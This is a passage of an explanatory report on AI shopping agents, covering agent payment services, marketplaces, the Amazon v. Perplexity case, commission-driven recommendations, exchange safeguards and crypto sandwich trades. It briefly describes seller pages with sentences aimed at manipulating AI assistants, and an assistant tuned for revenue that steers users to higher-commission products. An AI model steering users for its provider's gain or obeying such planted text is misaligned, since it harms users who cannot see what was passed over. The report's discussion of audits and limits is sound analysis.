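Companies are adopting the protocols faster than shoppers are letting agents spend their money. Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that in September 2026, Mastercard began letting cardholders give an agent a virtual card it can use without asking each time. Cardholders can cap the amount, restrict the retailers or require approval before checkout. Visa had already worked with the software company Alchemy on a virtual card for agents, but described its own Intelligent Commerce service as still being deployed. Meta's shopping agent, Muse, finds products and fills in the checkout, but the user must give final approval.

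AP2 has moved toward becoming an industry standard. Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for secure logins and will continue developing AP2 through its working groups. Transaction counts are much higher for x402, a protocol that programs use to pay for data and online services, often in stablecoins. Jiang and colleagues cite a reported total of more than 75 million x402 transactions in a recent 30-day period. This total is a poor measure of household shopping, since one agent can make many tiny payments for data during a single task.

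In a survey commissioned by the payments company ACI Worldwide, only 7% of US and UK fashion shoppers said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval, even under conditions set in advance. More than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them at all. The features they valued most were price-drop alerts and comparisons between retailers, each chosen by 35%, while 18% chose personalised suggestions. Clothes are a poor guide to other shopping, because people may enjoy choosing a jacket more than reordering printer ink.

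PYMNTS reports a higher figure, 23%, for trust in AI payments, but someone may trust an agent to enter card details correctly and still want to choose what to buy.

Uncertainty about who pays for mistakes may add to the reluctance. Mastercard told Sataua that purchases through its agent service would have the same protections as other card purchases, and that Verifiable Intent could help resolve disputes. The company did not say who would be responsible if an agent bought something outside its instructions.

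## Choosing a marketplace or assistant to stand between agent and seller

A payment mandate can restrict an agent to named shops, but the user has to know which shops are honest. A trusted intermediary makes that judgement for the user. It may be a marketplace where many sellers list their goods, or an assistant that chooses among sellers. Either can keep a naive agent away from most people who would exploit it, but the company running the intermediary may have its own reasons to exploit the user.

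### What an intermediary can do

Suppose the shop that falsely claims to have only one $400 dishwasher left sells through a marketplace. Before listing anything, the marketplace can check who the seller is and whether customers have complained about it. It can make every seller state the model, delivered price and stock in standard fields, so that an agent compares figures instead of sales talk. It can also remove countdown timers and sentences addressed to AI assistants. After the sale, it can hold the $400 until the dishwasher arrives, refund the user if it never does, and expel a seller that keeps misleading people.

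Standard fields help only if sellers fill them in, and few are ready to. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) cites a finding that 15% of merchants have product data that agents can read.

A marketplace can protect buyers from sellers who never deliver by holding the payment until the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived. Alipay, the payment service of the Chinese company Alibaba, began this way. The user should give this confirmation, because an agent can read a courier's tracking page but can't see whether the goods are damaged. Holding the payment doesn't help a buyer who paid $80 too much for a dishwasher that arrives undamaged.

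Expulsion deters lying by threatening a seller's future profits. If a seller gains $80 from each lie and would lose $2,000 by being expelled, lying is unprofitable once each lie carries more than a 4% chance of expulsion. Marketplaces rely heavily on complaints to find dishonest sellers, but a user whose agent did the shopping never saw the seller's page and may not know there was anything to complain about. A marketplace with many agent customers would therefore have to look for lies itself, for instance by checking whether a shop that claims to have "one left" goes on to sell twenty.

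Existing marketplace guarantees were mostly built for human buyers. Amazon's A-to-z Guarantee refunds customers when an independent seller's goods don't arrive or don't match the description, but it doesn't cover a bad price, and Amazon might contest a claim if an agent it forbids placed the order. Walmart designed its Agent Profiles specifically for agents. PYMNTS reports that Walmart planned to launch them in November 2026 and that they hide card details from the agent. Customers can either confirm each order or set a limit of $50, $100 or $200. These limits work outside the agent, as a spending limit should, but they apply only at Walmart, so a user who sets a $200 cap at each of three retailers has allowed the agent to spend $600.

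### Three ways to shop

| Choice | Advantages | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's own assistant | The shop admits it, and it can use the shop's stock data and the user's past orders | It usually searches one shop, which profits from what it recommends |
| An independent agent that buys across shops | It can find the same dishwasher elsewhere for $320 | It needs access to the user's accounts, shops may block it, and refunds depend on each shop |
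| A closed marketplace, which admits only approved sellers and agents | Screened sellers and one refund procedure | Fewer sellers, fees that may raise prices, and difficulty in leaving |

A closed marketplace is worth more to a user whose agent is more naive. In a hypothetical example, a user spends $1,000 a month and the marketplace's fees raise prices by 3%, or $30. If the agent loses $200 a month on the open web and $5 inside the marketplace, using the marketplace saves the user $165 after fees. If a better agent loses $20 outside and $1 inside, using the marketplace leaves the user $11 worse off. A user whose agent has improved may therefore be paying for protection the agent no longer needs.

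Of the three, only an independent agent has no stake in a particular shop, but it gains one if shops pay it. PYMNTS reports that 80% of merchants expect to pay a fee or commission on sales made through agents.

### Which agents the big retailers admit

Home Depot has said it will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for. PYMNTS reports that Home Depot and Meta are discussing how Meta's agent, Muse, should do this. Walmart's profiles also give outside agents access, within limits the customer sets.

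Amazon blocks AI agents it hasn't authorised. It began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, on the evening of 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions of use they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse keeps these details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them.

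Amazon had already blocked the program that gathers training data for ChatGPT. In November 2025, it also blocked the one that fetches live pages for ChatGPT's users (Modern Retail, 2025). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block the shopping agents of Google and OpenAI as well.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's case against Perplexity concerns whether Amazon can also use the law to keep agents out. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for its user. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025), Perplexity had agreed to an earlier request to stop using its agents on Amazon, then started again when it released Comet.

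Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet assistant, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) described the dispute as centering on Perplexity's decision not to send a "user-agent string" showing that the user had switched on an AI agent. The string would have let Amazon block the assistant. According to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*, Amazon claimed that Comet instead falsely identified itself as Google's Chrome browser.

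To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the district court thought Amazon was likely to succeed. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and that Amazon's staff had spent many hours, worth well over $5,000, detecting and blocking it. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the customer's permission was not enough to authorise the access.

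Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and from using or creating Amazon accounts for them. Perplexity also had to destroy the data it had collected this way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Chesney put the order on hold for seven days to let Perplexity appeal. By 17 March, two judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had suspended the order, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

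On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Smith's opinion for the three judges depends on who "accesses" Amazon, and therefore on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

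Amazon argued that the servers' instructions were enough because they direct an autonomous assistant. It relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a shopper's address at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's site. It also cited a case about a browser extension that recorded what Facebook had already sent to its users.

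Smith found neither precedent a good fit. The judges in the Power Ventures case had assumed there was access without discussing it, and the browser extension only collected data passively, while Comet's assistant acts. Smith therefore turned to the wording of the statute, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and read that word to mean a person or a company, with the assistant as a tool. The Supreme Court has described access as entering a computer system, and on the evidence presented, the user entered Amazon's system with the assistant's help. The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

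The act is mainly a criminal law, and courts resolve real ambiguity in such laws in favour of the accused, which also supported this reading. So did the risk to Perplexity's customers, who might be guilty of helping if the company were illegally accessing Amazon. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution. In *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction*, Patel (2026) had seen the same danger for users in the March ruling.

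The decision is narrow. Smith left open whether Perplexity might count as accessing Amazon if evidence showed it had more control over the assistant, and whether it could be liable under other laws. Under the opinion, Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported the request and argued that the panel had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September, which left Comet free of the injunction.

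Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse. Constantin writes that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon can prove this, it might reopen the question of control. The contract argument is also awkward for users, because the ruling protects Perplexity by treating the user as the visitor, and the user has agreed to Amazon's conditions.

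### Protecting shoppers or protecting the shop

Amazon says exclusion protects its customers. In its evidence to the court, it warned that Comet's assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product. It also pointed to security risks. It compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

In Li and colleagues' mock marketplaces, the shop's own page design steered agents, partly through sponsored placement, which Amazon also sells. This made the agents much less likely to buy the best product, so the worry about poor choices is reasonable. A retailer that wanted to help agents choose well could give them a plain list of products and prices.

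Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the Ninth Circuit either. Smith called it weak, noting that only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. The court concluded that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

Perplexity says Amazon is protecting its own business, arguing in its appeal that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Experiments by Allouah and colleagues make the advertising motive plausible, since a "sponsored" label made the agents they tested slightly less likely to choose a product. Amazon has also tested Buy for Me, a feature that buys from other brands' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Scot Wingo, who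 runs a company that helps retailers prepare for AI agents, told Modern Retail that Amazon wants to be the internet's "front door".

Both motives are probably real, but a general ban goes further than the safety concerns require. Home Depot's rule deals with agents that hide what they are, and Walmart's profiles deal with card details and overspending, and both still let customers use an agent of their choice. Identification does carry a risk for the user, because a shop that can recognise an agent can also show it a higher price or a more manipulative page. A duty on agents to identify themselves should therefore come with a duty on shops not to treat them worse.

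### An assistant that earns a commission

Suppose an assistant is choosing between two $200 vacuum cleaners for a user to whom model A is worth $220 and model B is worth $250. The maker of A pays the assistant's provider an 8% commission ($16), and the maker of B pays 2% ($4). Recommending A instead of B earns the provider $12 more but leaves the user $30 worse off.

The provider's main reason to recommend B is that a user who discovers the steering may leave. If each user is worth $150 in future income, steering is profitable as long as fewer than 8% of users notice and leave (12 ÷ 150 = 0.08). Few may notice, because someone who delegates a purchase doesn't see the vacuum cleaner that the assistant passed over.

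If the provider tries several versions of the assistant and keeps whichever earns the most, it may end up with one that recommends A more often, even though nobody told it to. An investigator would then find no written instruction to favour A.

Equal commission rates would remove the reason to prefer A, but a percentage still rewards high prices. At 5%, the provider earns $20 on the $400 dishwasher and $16 on the same model at $320. A fixed fee per purchase avoids that problem but rewards unnecessary purchases. A subscription avoids both problems, but the user has to pay for it openly.

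In *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012), the economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani model the same conflict among financial advisers. An adviser can make an effort to learn which product suits a customer, and earns a commission on a sale. If customers are wary, commissions can be useful because the adviser earns nothing unless the customer trusts the advice enough to buy, and so has a reason to learn what suits them. If customers naively assume the advice is unbiased, high prices and high commissions become a way to exploit them. Requiring advisers to disclose commissions can then protect naive customers, but banning or capping commissions may leave advisers with too little reason to learn what suits each customer.

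A shopping assistant needs computing time to investigate, and its provider has to pay for that somehow. The model therefore gives some support to allowing commissions while making them visible. But it assumes that the customer decides after hearing the advice. If an agent buys without asking, the customer has no chance to decide or to be wary of the advice.

The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* warns of hidden incentives, manipulation, bias, lock-in and a loss of consumer agency, according to Pinsent Masons' *CMA examines agentic AI and algorithmic collusion*. Lock-in makes steering more profitable because fewer users leave when they notice it. If switching assistants is so tedious that only half of those who notice leave, steering in the vacuum cleaner example stays profitable for the provider until 16% of users notice.

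### Checking the intermediary

The most direct way to check whether commissions affect an assistant's recommendations is a ranking audit. A regulator with access to the provider's system can run the same 1,000 requests twice, changing only which of two vacuum cleaners, A or B, pays an 8% commission and which pays 2%. If the assistant recommends A in 70% of runs when A pays more and in 40% when it pays less, the commission changes how often A is recommended by 30 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about two points, so chance could not explain it. The auditor should test the version customers use and repeat the audit after updates.

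Outsiders can't change the commissions, but they can compare what different assistants recommend. A user can give two assistants the same ten requests and compare the delivered prices and how well each product fits. One more expensive recommendation proves little, because the product may be better or the delivery faster, but consistently higher prices for identical products are a good reason to change assistants. A regulator can also complete the purchases and return some of the goods to test whether refunds are paid as promised.

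Disclosure is most useful when it gives amounts. "We earn $16 on this model and $4 on the alternative" shows the user which product the assistant has a financial reason to favor and names another to ask about, while "We may earn a commission" does neither. A user who sees only the recommended product will find it hard to judge how the payment affected the recommendation, even with the disclosure that Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would require.

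Users can check that they are able to switch assistants before they need to by exporting their preferences and order history, cancelling their current assistant's access to their cards, and placing one order through a competitor. Bartholomew and Becher's proposal to let users take their preferences and order history with them would make switching easier. It wouldn't help much at a shop that admits only its own assistant, because users who want another one have to shop elsewhere.

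## Halting trading and cancelling mistaken trades

A stock exchange also stands between buyers and sellers, but it can do more to protect a careless trader than most shopping marketplaces. It can refuse trades at extreme prices, pause trading when a price moves too fast, and cancel some mistaken trades afterwards. Programs have traded shares for decades and made some very expensive mistakes, so US regulators and exchanges have added safeguards at each stage of an order.

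Suppose an agent trading for a small investment fund is selling 20,000 shares in a large company. The shares trade at $25. The agent's minimum price should be $24.90, but it misplaces the decimal point and enters $2.49. An exchange fills the highest bids first, so the mistake does little harm if there are enough bids near $25 to buy all the shares. If there aren't, the order keeps selling to lower and lower bids. With no safeguards, the fund could lose up to 20,000 × ($24.90 − $2.49) = $448,200.

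### Checks before the order reaches the exchange

Most traders reach an exchange through a broker. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, made brokers responsible for the orders they let through when it adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires a broker's controls to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or that look like mistakes. According to SEC staff guidance in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls for Brokers* (2014), brokers must check each order's price and size, look for duplicates, and keep a running total for each customer. The checks apply whether a person or a program created the order.

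Under the rule, which sets no fixed percentages, the broker chooses limits that suit the customer's business, finances and usual trading, and must be able to justify them. A broker that rejects any sell order priced more than 10% below the market would stop the $2.49 order here, and the fund would lose nothing.

Customers cannot switch the checks off, because the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of them. The broker can use another company's software only if that company is independent of the customer. The broker's chief executive must also certify the controls every year. A spending limit kept outside a shopping agent also depends on separating whoever spends from whoever checks.

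Some brokers' checks still have gaps. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists common failings such as exempting certain types of order from the price check or setting unreasonable limits. If the fund's broker exempted this type of order, the order with the $2.49 minimum would reach the exchange.

A kill switch cancels all of a trader's waiting orders at once and blocks new ones. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have one. It is most useful against a program that keeps sending bad orders. A single bad order may execute in less than a second, before anyone can react, and a kill switch doesn't reverse completed trades.

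### Price bands and pauses

The exchange has its own checks. MIAX Pearl (2025), for example, describes a "trading collar" that prevents an incoming order from executing too far from the market price. For a $25 share, the collar would be at least 10% wide on each side, so it would stop the fund's order at $22.50 or lower.

A tighter limit applies first under the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan, which covers all US exchanges. Shares can trade only within a band around their average price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the plan sets the band at 5% either side for those in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes, which contain the larger US companies, and 10% for most others. The 5% bands widen to 10% in the last 25 minutes of the day.

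The fund's shares are in a large company, so the lower band is $25 − 0.05 × $25 = $23.75. The order sells to every bidder down to that price and then stops. If the exchange reprices the unsold shares to $23.75, they become the lowest offer in the market and the stock enters a "limit state". Unless someone buys or cancels those shares within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five. By this point the fund has lost at most 20,000 × ($24.90 − $23.75) = $23,000.

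Because the band follows recent prices, it slows a fall but doesn't prevent it. The five-minute pause is long enough for a person or a separate program to notice the misplaced decimal point, provided one of them is checking. If nobody corrects the order during the pause, it may be filled at even lower prices afterwards.

Market-wide circuit breakers wouldn't help the fund, since they respond only to a fall in the whole market. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for investors, gives the thresholds as one-day falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. pauses trading for 15 minutes. After that time, only a 20% fall stops trading, as JD Supra's *Refresher on U.S. Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* explains. A 20% fall at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

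### Cancelling a trade, by day and by night

Exchanges can also cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, one so far from the previous price that it was obviously a mistake. They now do this much less during regular hours (9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m.), because in 2022 they limited such reviews, reasoning that price bands already give similar protection (SEC, 2022). FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, the matching rule for trades away from exchanges, still allows a regular-hours review in a few cases, such as when the price bands failed or a trade went through during a halt. The fund's sales at $23.75 or above are inside the band, so they stand.

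The rules are looser at night. Major US exchanges scheduled overnight trading to begin at 9 p.m. on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Overnight trades, which had so far gone through brokers and private venues, made up only 0.8% of volume between April and June. With so few buyers, a careless order can move the price a long way.

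In August 2026, the SEC approved temporary overnight bands under the price-band plan, which had no substantive amendments in 2025. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets the bands at 20%, measured from the day's closing price or the last sale by 7:45 p.m., whichever gives more room. For shares that closed at $1 or more, the band is at least $3 wide on each side. Reaching the edge of the band doesn't trigger an automatic pause, but the exchange can halt the stock for the rest of the night.

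Cancellation therefore matters more at night. Nasdaq uses its clearly erroneous rules in the new session, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026). NYSE Arca does too, and it also lets firms block all overnight trades in advance, as PolicyRisk's *NYSE Arca Launches Overnight Trading Hours* reports. This table applies FINRA's percentages to a mistaken sale of a large company's shares, assuming that the price was steady beforehand:

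| Price before the mistake | Lowest price the daytime band allows | Lowest price the overnight band allows | Overnight sale can be cancelled at or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $9.50 | $7 | $8 |
| $25 | $23.75 | $20 | $20 |
| $40 | $38 | $32 | $36 |
| $100 | $95 | $80 | $94 |

At night, the fund's order could sell at prices as low as $20 and lose up to $98,000. A sale at exactly $20 could be cancelled, but one at $20.50 would stand. For a $100 share, cancellation protects against many more bad sales than the band does. A sale at $85 is inside the band, for example, but could be cancelled because it is 15% below the previous price.

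A FINRA officer generally must act within 30 minutes of learning about the trade, and no later than the start of trading the next day. The officer can consider other evidence, such as a system failure or news about the company. Both sides receive notice and can usually appeal.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The market was already falling when a large fund's automated program, set to sell $4.1 billion of index futures regardless of price, added to the selling pressure. As buyers withdrew, some shares sold for a penny. The market-wide circuit breakers did not halt trading because, according to the SEC, the lowest threshold at the time was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow fell by about 9%.

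Afterwards the exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, 20,761 of them in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*, which cites the regulators' preliminary report. For a share that had traded at $40, the cut-off was $16. Someone who sold at $15 got the share back and lost nothing, while someone who sold at the better price of $17 lost $23.

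Many traders objected to the 60% cut-off. The regulators' final report, reproduced in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), warns that uncertainty about cancellations can make people less willing to trade. According to an extract on TraderPlanet, traders also complained that the exchanges' process for choosing which trades to cancel was not transparent. Within weeks of the crash, regulators introduced five-minute pauses for any S&P 500 share that moved 10% in five minutes. They later replaced these pauses with price bands.

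### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a large US broker, sent millions of unintended orders to the market over 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders. According to the SEC's order against the firm, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them. Knight lost more than $460 million getting rid of these positions.

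Very few of these trades were eligible for cancellation. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight's loss was about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, or $1.16 for each share it traded. Most of the trades were at prices that would not have looked absurd. Today's rules probably would not have rescued Knight either, because FINRA still uses a 30% threshold when a mistake involves 20 or more stocks within five minutes, and most daytime trades are no longer reviewable.

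As with a money pump, a price check on each order would have let most of the trades through, but a limit on the running total would have stopped them. Knight had the information it needed to enforce such a limit, but its risk-monitoring tool was not connected to the software that sent the orders, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, so trading did not stop automatically when the firm passed its own capital limits.

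Knight also shows why a firm needs a kill switch it can use before anyone understands the fault. Its engineers looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. They removed new code from seven servers that had been working properly, which made the problem worse.

The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that Knight nearly went bankrupt. It survived because investors put in $400 million within days. The SEC (2013) later fined it $12 million in the first enforcement case under the Market Access Rule.

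### Who loses when an exchange cancels a trade

Cancelling the sale of a share for a penny seems fair, since the buyer can hardly have expected to keep it. Cancelling is harder to justify when the buyer has already relied on the trade.

Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $15 during the Flash Crash that were worth $40 shortly before. To limit the risk, the trader immediately sells 1,000 shares at $22 on another exchange. The exchanges then cancel the purchase, because $15 is below the $16 cut-off, but let the sale stand. The trader now owes 1,000 shares and has to buy them at $40 once the price recovers, losing $18,000. Traders who expect such treatment will stay out of the next crash, when almost nobody else is willing to buy, leaving even fewer bids for careless sellers.

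Adjusting the price would do less damage than cancelling the trade. If the exchange raised the purchase price from $15 to $16, the seller would get a little more and the trader would still have the shares needed for the sale at $22. It would also remove the odd result that selling at $15 is better than selling at $17. However, the seller would still bear most of the loss. The policy of ICE Endex (2025), a European energy exchange, allows both price adjustment and cancellation.

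Cancellation may also make traders careless, since they can keep mistakes that make money and ask for the reversal of those that don't. But Knight had not connected its risk monitor to its orders, even though it had no assurance that anyone would cancel its trades. The prospect of a ruinous loss does not reliably make a firm guard against faults it hasn't imagined. These points favour compulsory checks before trading, and a cancellation rule with a high threshold that everyone knows in advance.

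### Do price bands calm the market?

A price band may make the price more likely to reach the band's limit. Traders who fear being unable to sell once the price reaches the limit have a reason to sell earlier, and if many do, they push the price there. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience in January 2016 looked much like this. A new rule paused the market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market reached both thresholds within half an hour of opening, the second within minutes of the pause ending. Regulators suspended the rule that day, after four days of trading. The market might have fallen anyway, but investors had good reason to sell quickly when a further drop of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day.

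The economists David Cho, Jeffrey Russell, George Tiao and Ruey Tsay found something similar in Taiwan, where share prices could move by at most 7% a day. Prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence that they did so near the lower limit was weak.

Traders have less to fear from a short pause. During the Flash Crash, the price of the main stock-index future stabilised and began to recover just after a five-second pause in trading. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath found that pauses in individual stocks on Nasdaq interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased afterwards.

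The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states under the current US bands during the year, 29% more than in 2024, and 10,763 pauses. Nearly nine out of ten limit states therefore ended within 15 seconds without a pause. The committee concluded that the bands needed no adjustment. Its figures don't test for a magnet effect, because they don't show how prices would have behaved without the bands. According to an SEC notice, the exchanges believe that the bands have reduced the harm from sudden price moves and mistaken trades, but the exchanges also run the system.

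The evidence that price bands calm a market panic is therefore weak. But they do stop an agent that misplaces a decimal point from selling a $25 share for $2.49 in one go, however other traders react to the limit.

### What carries over to shopping

Checks before payment carry over best to AI agents because they need no information about the rest of the market. Spending limits are one example, and a digital wallet could also check for duplicate orders and unusually large quantities, as brokers do. Knight's mistake would be easy to repeat with a monitor that only emails the user when an agent has overspent, because the email will not stop the next purchase.

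Shopping agents should have kill switches too. A user should be able to press one button in the wallet app that withdraws the agent's permission to pay and cancels any orders that shops have not yet accepted. Like a spending limit, the button has to work without the agent's cooperation.

Price bands are much harder to copy. Every ordinary share in a company is the same, and US markets publish each sale almost at once, so everyone can calculate the same reference price. A dishwasher may come with installation, a longer warranty or free delivery, and shops rarely publish what customers paid. If one shop charges $400 and another $320, either price might be normal. A wallet that applied the 5% share-price band around $320 would reject anything above $336, probably including many reasonable purchases.

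Sellers could also manipulate a reference price based on advertised offers. A shop that wanted $400 for the dishwasher could set up three sham listings at $500 to make its own offer look cheap. Completed sales are harder to fake because someone has to pay for them, but only marketplaces and large retailers have enough of them to calculate a reference price. Bands are most realistic for standard products with a barcode and many sales, such as printer ink, and least realistic for antiques or handmade furniture.

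No one can pause all shops at once, as an exchange can halt trading. The nearest equivalent to an exchange is an agent provider whose agents all use the same model. If a false rumour of a shortage makes them order 5,000 dishwashers in an hour instead of the usual 50, the provider can stop them and investigate. To notice the surge, it would have to watch orders across all its users, because each order may look normal on its own.

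Reversing a purchase also costs more than cancelling a share trade, because an exchange can cancel a trade by changing a record, whereas a dishwasher may already be on a lorry. An honest seller can suffer the same harm as the trader with the $18,000 loss. For example, a hotel that accepts an agent's booking and turns away another guest may be left with an empty room if the agent's user cancels.

### A cancellation rule for agent purchases

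Buyers can already undo many purchases through card reversals and rights of withdrawal. A separate rule for obvious mistakes would help mainly where those protections are missing, as with company purchases and hotel bookings. FINRA's rule is a useful model because it relies on a few facts that a third party can check rather than on what the trader intended.

| Question | FINRA's rule for shares | Possible rule for agent purchases |
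|---|---|---|
| What is the price compared with? | Usually the last sale before the trade | The median of recent completed sales of the same product, including delivery |
| How large must the difference be? | 6% to 20% for most single-stock trades outside regular hours | Perhaps 50%, announced in advance |
| How quickly must someone act? | Generally within 30 minutes of learning of the trade | Within a day, and before dispatch if possible |
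| Who decides? | A FINRA officer | A marketplace, payment firm or arbitrator that earns nothing from the sale |
| What must the party asking for cancellation show? | A genuine technical fault, if that caused a trade outside the price bands | The agent's instructions and a log of the purchase |
| Can the other side object? | Usually, by appealing | Yes, with proof of any costs it has already paid |

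With a 50% threshold and a median of $320, the rule would cancel a dishwasher purchase at $480 or more. The $400 purchase would stand, even though a false stock notice caused it. Lowering the threshold to 20% would cancel that purchase, but also sales by honest shops that charge more for installation. The rule would protect users from absurd prices and leave ordinary overcharging to consumer law.

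The rule for agent purchases should also cover quantities far above the user's instructions or past orders, even when the price is normal. FINRA's rule has no such test. An agent that buys ten times as many shares as it meant to, at a fair price, can usually sell the extra ones within seconds for nearly what it paid, but a household that receives ten dishwashers has no market where it can do the same.

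The user or agent provider should pay the shop's actual costs, such as $30 for a delivery it had already arranged. This protects honest shops and leaves some of the cost with the side that made the mistake. A shop that helped cause the mistake, for example by hiding the quantity box, shouldn't receive the payment.

A large marketplace could introduce such a rule through its terms, because it has the sales records to set a reference price and can hold the money until the deadline. It would need an outside arbitrator for its own sales and for those on which it earns a commission. Independent shops would first have to share their sales data and agree on who decides.

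## Trading where no one can reverse a transaction

A cancellation rule works only if someone can cancel a trade. In most crypto markets no one can, and any person or program can trade without approval. These permissionless markets lack most of the protections that shoppers and share traders have, so they give some idea of what happens to naive software without those protections.

### Why a completed trade stands

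Suppose an agent spends $10,000 on a new token on Ethereum, paying in a stablecoin, a token designed to stay worth one dollar. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record of transactions that thousands of computers keep in identical copies. Every 12 seconds, a computer that helps maintain the record, called a validator, proposes a block of new transactions, and other validators vote on it. After about 15 minutes the block is final, and removing it would require validators to break the rules on a huge scale and forfeit the deposits they put up.

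The exchange where the agent trades is usually a program on the blockchain too. It has no equivalent of the FINRA officers who can hear complaints about mistaken share trades. The agent's user can ask the other side to return the money, but may know the other side only as a string of letters and numbers.

Most of Ethereum's users made an exception in 2016, when they agreed to change the record to undo the theft of about $50 million from an investment fund. They have not done so for later thefts. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at a particular address, which stops a thief from spending them but doesn't by itself return them to the victim.

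### A sandwich in numbers

Before a transaction enters a block, it normally waits in a public queue called the mempool, where anyone can read it. A bot that sees the agent's $10,000 order can carry out what traders call a sandwich, buying the same token first, letting the agent's purchase push the price up, and then selling.

The exchange program holds a pool of dollars and tokens and sets the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose the pool contains $100,000 and 100,000 tokens, so the product is 10 billion. When the agent adds $10,000, the pool has $110,000 and must keep 90,909 tokens (10 billion ÷ 110,000). The agent gets the other 9,091.

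If a bot spends $5,000 first, it gets 4,762 tokens, and the agent's $10,000 then buys only 8,282. The bot then sells its tokens back to the pool for $5,971, a profit of $971 before fees. If the bot spent $50,000 first, the agent would get 4,167 tokens.

The agent can protect itself with a slippage limit, the largest shortfall from the quoted amount that it will accept. With a 1% limit, the trade fails unless the agent receives at least 9,000 tokens. If the bot spends more than $528 before the agent's order, that order will fail and won't push up the price for the bot.

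| | No bot | Bot spends $5,000, no limit | Bot, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens the agent receives | 9,091 | 8,282 | 9,000 |
| Agent's shortfall | – | 809 tokens | 91 tokens |
| Bot's profit before fees | – | $971 | $110 |

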